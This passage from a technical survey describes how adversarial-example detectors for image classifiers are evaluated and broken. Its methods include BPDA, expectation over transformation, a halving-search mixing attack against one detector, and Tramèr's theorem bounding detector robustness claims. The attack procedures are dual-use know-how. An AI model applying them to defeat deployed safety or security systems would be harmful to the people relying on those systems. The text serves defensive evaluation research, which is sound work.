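| Compare with an attack that ignores the detector | The adaptive attack does clearly better | The detector's part of the loss is badly chosen or weighted |
| Compare with single-step, black-box and random attacks | The full white-box attack does best | The gradient is misleading |
| Compare the loss on successes and failures | Successes have the better loss | The loss rewards something other than success |

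An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a real photograph of another class that the system accepts. Full success is therefore always possible, so an unlimited attack that falls short of it is faulty, and reaching it is no evidence against the defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead report how large a change such an attack needs. Against a detector for speech recognition, every unlimited attack succeeded. The largest change to the sound had a median of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system, so the detector added very little.

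The number of steps matters most for defences with unhelpful gradients. One such defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image switches many units on or off. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, attacked an adversarially trained version of it. The network classified 63.6% of images correctly when each attack had at most 3 seconds per image, but only 17.7% when each had 30 seconds. By contrast, when Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps of one of their own attacks to 200 and tried ten starting points, the defence's accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which is reasonable evidence that their search had finished.

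Mixup Inference shows why the adaptive attack should clearly beat the oblivious one. This defence blends the input with several other images, classifies each blend and averages the outputs. An attack that ignored the blending left 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the designers' adaptive attack left about 57%. The designers had run several separate attacks and averaged the perturbations, but averaging failed attacks usually produces another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient computation and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5% accuracy under attack, so Mixup Inference had added almost nothing. The joint attack on TriScore with λ = 1 would also have failed this check on ResNet-50, where it did worse than the attack that ignored the detector.

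A failed attack can also be compared with weaker attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with many steps can stop after one. If the weaker attack succeeds more often, the stronger one is using its extra information or steps badly. Random sampling is the crudest attack to compare against. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example and PGD finds none, the gradient is leading PGD away from it.

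The last check is whether the attack's loss is consistent, Tramèr and colleagues' term for a loss whose improvement always makes the attack stronger. A loss can be easy to optimise without being consistent. The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, used a loss that rewarded fooling detectors the attacker did not need to fool, so even a perfect search would waste part of its budget. A tester can look for this fault by sorting the attacked images by their loss. If some failed attacks have a better loss than successful ones, more steps may turn a successful attack into a failed one.

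An attack that passes all six checks may still miss a weakness, because the checks detect faults in a search but do not show how to find a better one.

### Approximating a missing gradient

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Both 100 and 101 become 96, so a tiny change has no effect. The gradient is zero, and PGD stays where it started. A larger change does have an effect, since 113 becomes 128.

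Athalye and colleagues get around such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, so the attacker treats the derivative of g as 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

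In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 96 and uses it to change the 100. If the gradient is positive, the value rises over several steps until it passes 112 and the defence rounds it to 128.

The attacker has to keep the real step when computing the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute for this too, the attack failed completely or was many times less effective. BPDA tends to need more iterations than ordinary PGD, since each gradient is slightly wrong.

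The choice of substitute can greatly affect an attack's success. Yao and colleagues attacked a defence that converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Treating the conversion as if it left the image unchanged reduced accuracy to 18.5%. Training a small two-layer network to imitate the conversion and using its gradient reduced accuracy to 3.7%. Against defences that compress the image as a JPEG file, treating the compression as if it left the image unchanged was the better approximation.

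### Averaging over randomness

A defence that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose four runs give gradients of 3, −2, 2 and 1 for the same colour value. The average is 1, so raising the value helps the attacker overall, but an attacker who used only the second run would lower it.

The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the average gradient over n runs with random choices r₁ to rₙ:

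∇ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_{rᵢ}(x)

Tramèr and colleagues used both techniques on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and estimates them from the rest. Its designers had used BPDA and restarted the attack several times, but restarts help little if every step follows a noisy gradient. With BPDA alone, 200 steps of PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%.

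They then investigated why the attack had stopped at 15%. When they removed the random step and attacked the network behind it directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made the network itself slightly robust, so a better attack on the whole defence would probably not gain much. Removing parts of a defence one at a time can explain why an attack still fails when the general checks cannot.

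### A detector that runs its own attack

The detector in Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, seemed to leave a white-box attacker no good option. The paper's subtitle is *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, and the weakness is that a gradient attack can change the label of almost any natural image within a few steps. Random noise, on the other hand, rarely changes it. Yu and colleagues test an input for both properties:

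- The noise test adds random noise and measures the total change in the class probabilities, Δ = ‖p(x) − p(x + noise)‖₁. It rejects the input if Δ is large.
- The step tests run PGD on the input and count the steps until the label changes, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class. They reject the input if either count is large.

As in The Odds are Odd, adding noise reveals an attacked image that has barely crossed into the wrong class. An image deep inside the wrong class passes the noise test but is detected because it takes too many steps to move it out of that class.

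Yu and colleagues attacked the detector with a budget of 0.1, about 26/255, which often distorts an image visibly. Their adaptive attack minimised

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label, and L₂ is the change under noise. L₃ and L₄ replace the two step counts because a count has no gradient. They measure whether a single step would nearly change the label, and the attack approximates their gradients with BPDA.

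The table shows the share of attacks the detector caught on ImageNet at a 20% false-positive rate when L₁ used the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.

| Attack's step size | Noise test alone | Targeted step test alone | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

All the tests together can catch fewer attacks than one test alone, because each must reject fewer clean images to keep the total rejected at 20%. Yu and colleagues took the shift between the first two columns as evidence that passing one test makes it harder to pass the other. They gave the same explanation for why L₂ returned to its original low level during the search while L₃ stayed high. But a search over a badly weighted sum of four terms would also produce this pattern.

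Their results contained other warning signs. On CIFAR-10, with the smallest step size, the detector caught 99.8% of attacks that used the cross-entropy loss but 37.4% of those that used the margin loss (the difference between logits in the Carlini–Wagner attack). Tramèr and colleagues write that the results for these two losses are normally within a few percentage points of each other. Looking for the cause, they found that the published code's version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can fall from about 1 to below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident, so the attack's steps could become far too small.

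The designers said they had left out the sign on purpose. The detector's own step tests also left it out, which weakened the detector. The step count is supposed to indicate the distance to another class, but without the sign it also depends on the gradient's length. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

Their attack abandons the four-part loss:

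1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to make an image x′ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.
2. Mix it with the original, x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, starting with α = 0.5.
3. If the mixture passes the noise test but needs too many steps, it is too deep in the wrong class, so move it halfway back towards the original.
4. If it fails the noise test but needs few steps, it is too close to the boundary, so move it towards x′.
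5. Stop when it passes both tests. If it fails both, make a new x′ and start again.

Every mixture stays within the budget because x_α − x = α(x′ − x) and α is at most 1. The attacker must also check that the label is still wrong, since the original image usually passes both tests. The update rule printed in the paper changes α in the opposite direction, which works only if α is the share of the original image.

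Here is an invented example, with thresholds of 0.5 for the change under noise and 10 for the number of steps.

| α | Change under noise | Steps needed | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | Towards x′ |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 25 | Towards the original |
| 0.625 | 0.4 | 8 | Stop, as the mixture passes |

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 evenly spaced mixtures. This took several minutes per image and sometimes missed a suitable mixture because it lay less than a ten-thousandth of the way from one end. The halving search stayed within the original budget and reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the attacked images.

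Natural images pass both tests, so an image can have both properties. Yu and colleagues expected that an attacker could not find a mislabelled image near the original that also passed both. Their own attack failed to find such images because its loss was hard to minimise, and they mistook this failure for evidence that the tests conflict.

### What automated search adds and misses

A tester who lacks the time or skill to design such an attack can use an automatic tool. The most common is AutoAttack, which runs four fixed attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. However, AutoAttack is not adaptive,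 because it runs the same attacks against every defence.

Yao and colleagues built a tool that adapts the attack to the defence. It first tries removing layers of the network or replacing their gradients to find a version that is easier to attack. It then searches over attack methods, step sizes, losses and the number of random runs to average. It tries 64 combinations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. Finally, it looks for a second attack that works on the images the first one missed, and a third for the images both missed.

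On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool fooled the system on 3 to 51 percentage points more of the images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14 it did about as well, typically in half the time. It gained least on standard adversarially trained classifiers, where AutoAttack was already strong, and a great deal on CCAT, the defence that rejects low-confidence images. AutoAttack left CCAT with a robust accuracy of 77.6%, while the tool left it with 39.5% using three attacks and 26.9% using eight. The best handmade attack had left it with 31.6%.

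Against the detector of Yu and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The tool reduced it to 3.1% after searching for about eight hours on one graphics processor. It chose a relatively weak form of PGD. Yao and colleagues explain that the weakness helped because the attack did not make the classifier overconfident, and so did not push the image too deep into the wrong class. The tool did not find the mixing attack, which reduces accuracy to 0%, because its library contained no mixing step.

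An automatic attack tool can only combine the components in its library. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Low accuracy under the tool's attacks therefore shows that a defence is weak, but high accuracy may only mean that breaking the defence takes an attack outside the library.

### Turning a robust detector into a classifier

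A tester can also judge a claim without running an attack, by working out what the claim implies. Tramèr's theorem shows that a detector robust at budget ε can be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier's error rates, both on clean images and under attack, are no higher than the detector's.

The classifier keeps the detector's label for any input the detector accepts. Otherwise it outputs the label of an accepted image within ε/2 of the input, or a random label if there is none.

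To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean image x with label y. This means it accepts x as y and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The attacker submits an image x̂ within ε/2 of x.

If the detector accepts x̂, the label is y, since x̂ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an acceptable image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may return a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

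d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted x′, so it must have labelled x′ as y. The classifier therefore outputs y whatever the attacker does. It can fail only on clean images where the detector is not robust, which proves the theorem. With a budget of 8/255, for instance, the attacker changes each colour value by at most 4 steps and the search changes it by at most 4 more, so the result stays within 8 steps of the original.

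Tramèr compares this to error correction. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 001 or 011 knows there was an error, so the code detects up to two errors. To correct a message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one. If the sender sent 000, this corrects 001 but turns 011 into 111, so the code can correct only one error. In this comparison, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and an attacked image to a damaged one.

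Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to an image x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give it the correct label because it is close to x, and the wrong label because the detector accepted x̂. This is a contradiction, so the attack is impossible. But the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The defence of Chen and colleagues approximates this detector in practice by searching for a nearby image with a different label and rejecting the input if it finds one.

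Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must fail on at least a certain share of images at budget ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then fail on at least that share at budget 2ε. The paper states this budget as ε/2, but 2ε follows from the theorem.

### Twelve implausible claims

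To apply the theorem, Tramèr needed the robust accuracy with detection that each paper implied. Few papers report it, but many report the rates that limit it:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − clean error

The three kinds of failure may overlap, so the true figure could be higher. The calculation also assumes that each paper's attacks are the strongest possible, so it gives the robustness claimed in the paper, which may be far higher than the detector's actual robustness.

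Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing at the Layers*, presented JTLA, the detector based on nearest neighbours at every layer that Kaya and colleagues later brought close to guessing. On CIFAR-10, its classifier had 95% clean accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with a Euclidean budget of 4. The claimed robust accuracy is therefore at least

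1 − 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.05 = 56%

By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, whereas the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

The adaptive attack explains much of the gap. It was designed to surround the image's representations with neighbours from the wrong class, but it did not optimise against the detector's final score. It also targeted only one class, the one the network rated second most likely. Raghuram and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the network completely but the detector only partly, and might not know the detector's threshold or which layers it used.

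*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) described a detector that models how a network's inner layers activate for each class. It rejects an image if those activations suggest a different class from the network's output. Tramèr calculated that the detector's reported results amounted to a claim of at least 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of the attacks in the original tests did not take the detector into account.

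The table compares more of the claims with the best classifiers Tramèr had for each dataset. Feature squeezing rejects an image if smoothing or simplifying it changes the prediction too much.

| Defence | Data | Budget ε | Claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA | MNIST | 8.9 (Euclidean) | 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
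| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 claims were implausible in this way, and none of those papers mentioned the implication. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for claimed mathematical breakthroughs, which is that the method would also prove something much stronger that the paper never discusses.

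A plausible claim can also be false. The Odds are Odd passes the comparison easily, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke it completely. The detector of Yu and colleagues exceeds the best classifier by only two points. It missed 51% of attacks and rejected 20% of clean images, so it could claim little robustness even before counting the classifier's own errors. The comparison helps decide which claims need more testing, but passing it is not evidence that a defence is strong.

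Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the budget can succeed, so they can test the theorem without depending on the quality of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Allowing the system to reject inputs roughly doubled the budget it could withstand at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts. Tramèr cautions that this match is weaker evidence than it looks, since unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed change.

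### Today's best classifiers

Tramèr made the comparison with the classifiers of 2021, and the records have improved since then. Among the leading classifiers that Yao and colleagues tested that year, the best had a robust accuracy of 62.8%. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public ranking RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for a Euclidean budget of 0.5, none of them newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place on CIFAR-10 to the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.7% at 8/255. The record may be somewhat higher, because *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that removes small variations in a trained network's activations, reports improving on the best ranked result.

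The new record doesn't make the claims for the Mahalanobis detector or the generative classifier plausible. They imply classifiers with robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. The classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.7% at 8/255, and it can't do better at those larger budgets because they give the attacker more options.

The ranking has no results at Euclidean budgets of 1.45 or 2, so there is no current record to compare with the claims for JTLA and the detector of Miller and colleagues. Results at 8/255 don't convert to these budgets, because a Euclidean budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The old figures of 30% and 10% may also be somewhat low, because designers usually train for the standard budget of 0.5, and networks trained for larger budgets would probably do better at them. But the gaps are 45 and 46 percentage points, while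 the record at 8/255 rose by about 11 points in three years. Both claims therefore still look implausible, though the evidence against them is weaker than the original figures suggest.

### Where the comparison stops

The theorem's classifier is slow because it has to search a space with thousands of dimensions for an accepted image, and gradient descent may miss the only suitable one. A defender could therefore accept the theorem and argue that the slow classifier is as robust as the theorem implies.

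Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by spending more computation on each input. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly but still fail on new ones, which suggests they lack data more than computing power. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so a breakthrough is unlikely but still possible. The comparison can therefore cast doubt on a claim without refuting it.

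Detection still has a purpose despite the theorem. Miller and colleagues point out that the correct label is sometimes useless, for example when the attacker supplied the image and is the only person who will see the answer. Rejecting the image is then the better response, even if doing so reliably is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for patch attacks, which may change one small area of the image in any way, does not obey it. Two changes of 5 by 5 pixels in opposite corners are each small, but no small patch covers both. The proof of the converse also needs an image halfway between two others. If distance means the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no image halfway between them, so the proof of the converse can fail.

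Finally, the comparison means little if the budget lets the attacker change what the image shows. Raghuram and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 8.9 on handwritten digits, which Tramèr notes is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. The attacker can often turn a 1 into a real 7 from the dataset. A system that correctly labels the new image a 7 then counts as broken, and one that rejects the image has rejected an ordinary digit.

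## Reconstruction detectors that push attacks toward the target class

An attacker with a large enough budget can turn a handwritten 1 into a real 7. Three related defences were designed to make such a change the only way to succeed, even for an attacker with a small budget. Their detectors rebuild the input from what the network computed for the predicted class and check whether the result matches. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) introduced the method. Qin and colleagues developed it in the 2019 paper that proposed the undetected rate, and *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) added two more tests. Qin's doctoral dissertation, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks* (2020), describes the last of these defences in detail.

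### Rebuilding an image from one class

A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, which represents whether a feature is present and what its attributes are. In the last layer, each class has its own capsule. The capsule for the digit 4, for example, might encode the digit's slant and stroke thickness. The capsule that responds most strongly is called the winning capsule, and the network outputs its class.

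To rebuild the image, the system sets the values of all the losing class capsules to zero and passes what remains to a decoder, a small network that outputs an image. If v_j is the vector from the capsule for class j, r is the decoder and f(x) is the predicted label, the reconstruction error is

d(x) = ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖

During training, the decoder learns to rebuild each image from the capsule of its correct class, so it learns to draw only 3s from the capsule for 3. If an attacker alters a 4 so that the network labels it 3, the decoder receives the capsule for 3 and should draw something that doesn't match the input. Frosst and colleagues show a 6 and a 9 altered to get the label 1, and both reconstructions look more like a 1 than the altered digits do.

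Setting the losing capsules to zero matters because they may still contain a good description of the original digit. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that a version whose decoder received all the capsules detected attacks less well than one whose decoder received only the winning capsule. They also built a similar convolutional network, which divides the last hidden layer into one group of units per class, adds up each group to get that class's logit, and passes only the predicted class's group to the decoder.

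### Early attacks on the reconstruction error

Frosst and colleagues attacked their own detector by lowering the reconstruction error while changing the label. When they targeted the class 0 on photographs of house numbers, several of the ten images they show ended up looking like 0s. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they targeted trousers. The successful attacks on the capsule network resembled trousers, while those on two convolutional networks did not. They never got the capsule network to classify a shoe as trousers.

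These pictures are weak evidence that the detector forces a meaningful change, because the attacker had a very large budget. In the plain version of the attack, the budget grew by 0.01 with every step. If the version that also lowered the reconstruction error followed the same rule, 100 steps would have let the attacker change any value in the image to any other.

Qin and colleagues fixed the budget at 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for the other two datasets. Each round of their untargeted attack has two stages, where δ is the change to the image and c is the step size:

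1. Raise the classifier's loss: δ ← Proj(δ + c · β · sign(∇L)).
2. Lower the reconstruction error: δ ← Proj(δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇d)).

The weight β divides the step between the two goals, and they tuned it separately for each network and dataset. With a step of 0.01 and a β of 0.75, the first stage moves each value by 0.0075 and the second by 0.0025. The targeted version lowers the loss for the target class in the first stage. They also tried using a single weighted sum of the two losses, but that attack was weaker.

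On handwritten digits, plain targeted PGD made the capsule network assign the target label to 86% of images, but the detector caught all of them. The two-stage attack changed the label for only 50.7% of images, but 33.7% also went undetected. The table gives the two-stage attack's undetected rates (%) at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Data | Capsules, targeted | Capsules, untargeted | Convolutional, targeted | Convolutional, untargeted |
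|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 33.7 | 37.9 | 68.1 | 87.7 |
| Clothing | 29.8 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| House numbers | 79.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 99.5 |

The convolutional network here is the one whose decoder receives only the predicted class's group. Its targeted result for clothing comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 84.4% instead, probably a copying error, because the appendix lists that figure for a different, untargeted attack.

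Capsules did better in every column, but 97.5% is still almost total failure by the usual count. Qin and colleagues argue that this count is unfair to the detector. They show a random sample of undetected attacks on house numbers, and many of those against the capsule network look like the target digit, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Attacks on the capsule network also succeeded much more often when the original and target classes look alike. This is expected if the network relies on the same features as people, since a shirt should then be easier to turn into a T-shirt than a bag into a sweater. Neither finding measures how many of the undetected images had changed meaning, because only the researchers judged the pictures.

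### Three tests and a new training loss

The 2020 defence keeps the reconstruction error and adds two tests. It rejects an input x if any of the following is true:

1. The reconstruction error d(x) is above a threshold θ.
2. Another class gives a better reconstruction. The system rebuilds the image from each class capsule in turn and checks whether the predicted class has the smallest error.
3. The network gives the reconstruction a different label from the input, so f(r(v_f(x))) ≠ f(x).

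Qin illustrates the third test with an image of a house number 4 that PGD has altered so that the network labels it 3. The decoder rebuilds the image from the capsule for 3, but the network labels the reconstruction 4, so the system rejects the input.

The third test would be useless on a network trained in the usual way, because it rejected 33.46% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images. The designers therefore added a cycle-consistency loss to the network's training:

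ℓ_cyc(x) = L(f(r(v_f(x))), f(x))

L is a classification loss that is low when the network gives the reconstruction the same label as the input. The full training objective adds 0.0005 times this loss to the ordinary classification and reconstruction losses. This encourages the decoder to produce images that the network assigns to the predicted class, even if a different image would be slightly closer to the input.

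The network remained accurate on clean images, at 96.5% for SVHN, a standard dataset of house numbers, and 92.6% for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the reconstruction error alone was not enough to stop attacks, and combining all three tests worked best against every attack.

### Why an accepted image should look like the target

Suppose an attacker wants the system to accept a 4 as a 3, and the threshold θ is 12. The numbers in the table are invented.

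| Altered image, labelled 3 | Error from the capsule for 3 | Error from the capsule for 4 | Label of the reconstruction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still looks like a 4 | 14 | 9 | 4 | Fails all three tests |
| A blur with a lower error | 10 | 9 | 4 | Fails the second and third |
| A 4 whose reconstruction is a faint 4 | 8 | 9 | 4 | Fails the third |
| Redrawn as a 3 | 5 | 16 | 3 | Accepted |

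An input passes the third test only if the network labels its reconstruction a 3. The first test requires the input to be close to that reconstruction, and the second requires the reconstruction to match the input better than one made from the capsule for 4. If the reconstruction looks like a 3, the attacker must move the image toward a picture of a 3. The gradient of the reconstruction error also points in that direction, so even an attacker who is only trying to avoid the detector may end up drawing a 3.

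The triangle inequality shows how much this argument depends on the threshold. If x is the original image, x′ the attacked one and r the reconstruction, then

‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − r‖ ≤ B + θ

where B is the largest Euclidean change that the budget allows. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 16/255 gives a B of about 3.5. With a θ of 5, the attacker can succeed only if the decoder draws an image within 8.5 of the original that the network labels as the target class. A small θ leaves few such images unless the original already resembles the target. With a large θ, the original and the reconstruction may look quite different, and the attacked image can stay close to the original.

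The designer can't choose a small θ if the decoder rebuilds clean images badly, which is likely with photographs. Qin and colleagues point out that two photographs can show similar things and still be far apart in Euclidean distance. They also doubt that a capsule representing one object can describe a whole photograph with other things in it. The 2020 network partly addresses this with background capsules, which contribute to every reconstruction. But these capsules can also pass on information about the original object, since none of the three tests limits them to the background.

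The argument has a second gap. The third test relies on the network, not a person, to check whether the reconstruction looks like a 3. An attacker who can fool the network with the input may also be able to make the decoder produce a reconstruction that fools the network. The cycle-consistency loss trains the network and decoder to be consistent with each other on clean images, but it doesn't guarantee that their results on an attacked image would match a person's judgment.

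### The two-stage attack

The designers' adaptive attack adds the new tests to the two-stage attack from 2019. Each round takes a PGD step toward the target label, then a step that lowers

ℓ_r = α₁ℓ_g + α₂ℓ_l + α₃ℓ_cyc

- ℓ_g = ‖r(v_f(x′)) − x′‖ is the reconstruction error from the winning capsule.
- ℓ_l is minus the average reconstruction error from the losing capsules. Lowering it makes the other classes match the input less well.
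- ℓ_cyc is the cycle-consistency loss for the attacked image.

The two stages had equal weight on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the label stage had a weight of 0.75 and the detector stage 0.25. Qin reports that the attack's success rate had nearly stopped rising after 200 steps and that it reached 100% when the budget exceeded 50/255. The two-stage version also had a higher undetected rate than one that added all the losses together. These results suggest that the search was working, but the way the attack handles the three tests could be improved.

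The best weights on CIFAR-10 were α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 20, so the final attack was not directly optimized to pass the second test. Raising α₂ weakened the attack. Qin suggests that the losses conflict because the winning and losing reconstructions share the background capsules, which makes it hard to improve the winning reconstruction while worsening the others. On SVHN, the second test was more effective than the third against the adaptive attack, although the third had been better against ordinary attacks. This is less surprising because the adaptive attack did not directly target the second test.

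The form of ℓ_l may also have contributed to the problem. To pass the second test, the attacker only has to make the winning capsule's error smaller than the smallest losing one. Suppose the target capsule has an error of 10, the original class has 9, and the other eight classes have 50 each. Raising those eight errors to 60 lowers ℓ_l by almost 9, but the image still fails because of the original class. A better loss would be

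max(‖r(v_t) − x′‖ − min_{j≠t} ‖r(v_j) − x′‖, 0)

where t is the target class. This loss measures how far the image is from passing and becomes zero once it passes.

The fixed weights of the two stages are another possible weakness. Both stages use only the sign of the gradient, so the weights determine the change when the stages push a colour value in opposite directions. With equal weights, the two moves roughly cancel. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the value always moves in the label stage's direction, even after the network already gives the target label. At that point, selective descent, which Bryniarski and colleagues published a year later, would use the whole step to evade the detector. Orthogonal descent could stop each stage from undoing the other's progress. Either method might raise the undetected rate.

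All the results for the three-test defence in Qin come from its designers' own attacks. No independent attack on all three tests together seems to have appeared. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) did attack class-conditional reconstruction, the detection method of the 2019 defence. They report that they could bypass it by manipulating the signals that lower capsules send to the class capsules.

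### How much the detector contributed

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the adaptive attack had an undetected rate of 28.9%. Qin compares this with two earlier detectors, one being The Odds are Odd, which measures how logits change under noise, and the other a trained classifier that recognises attacked images.

| Detector | Undetected, Carlini–Wagner attack | Undetected, adaptive attack |
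|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | 0.1% | 97.8% |
| Classifier-based | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Three capsule tests | 4.6% | 28.9% |

The detectors that did best against an ordinary attack did worst against an adaptive one. But the comparison is uneven because each detector faced a different adaptive attack. The figures for the two earlier detectors come from a team that was trying to break The Odds are Odd, while the capsule detector was attacked by its own designers.

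The undetected rate also depends on the strength of both the detector and the classifier. The next table gives the share of attacks that got the target label, whether or not the detector caught them. In the black-box attacks, the attacker knew the network's design but not its parameters.

| Data and budget | White-box PGD | White-box adaptive | Black-box PGD | Black-box adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
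| SVHN, 16/255 | 96.0% | 69.0% | 28.7% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.3% | 46.8% | 15.5% | 12.9% |

Of every 100 white-box adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, about 53 failed to produce the target label and 29 succeeded undetected. The three tests caught only the remaining 18, or 38% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. The defence did better than the two earlier detectors mostly because its capsule classifier was harder to fool. Attacks on the earlier systems fooled the classifier almost every time.

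The training objective does not include attacked images, so something else must explain that resistance. Capsules may make a network harder to fool, or the gradients may be hard for PGD to follow. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, yet it reached its target for only 78% of CIFAR-10 images, so it probably did not search well. However, PGD reached 100% with a larger budget, and an attack that limits the sum of the absolute changes also succeeded every time. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that capsule networks are not more robust than convolutional ones against every attack.

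The SVHN results are better evidence that the detector changes what the attacker must do. Trying to evade it lowered the white-box attacker's success rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on CIFAR-10. It also raised the black-box attacker's success rate on SVHN from 28.7% to 37.0%. A change that makes a 4 look more like a 3 should transfer to other networks better than one that exploits a single network's quirks, so we would expect this rise if evading the detector made the images look more like their targets. On CIFAR-10, black-box success fell slightly.

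### What people saw in the accepted images

The designers checked the SVHN images by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. Five workers labelled each of the 1,500 images. They saw one image at a time, had no time limit and did not know the purpose of the study. If an image contained several digits, they labelled the one closest to the centre.

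The images came from five groups:

- clean test images
- black-box attacks that the capsule system mislabelled and accepted
- white-box attacks that the capsule system mislabelled and accepted
- black-box attacks that fooled an ordinary convolutional network
- white-box attacks that fooled the convolutional network

The convolutional network had the same structure as the capsule classifier except that a convolutional layer replaced the capsule layer. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255. The attacks on the capsule system included plain PGD and the adaptive version, while those on the convolutional network used only plain PGD.

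Among black-box attacks made within the same budget, people labeled 69.7% of those that the capsule system accepted as the target digit, compared with 14.3% of those that fooled the convolutional network. If the five groups were about equal in size, each contained around 300 images, and chance would usually move a result by no more than five or six percentage points, far too little to explain the difference.

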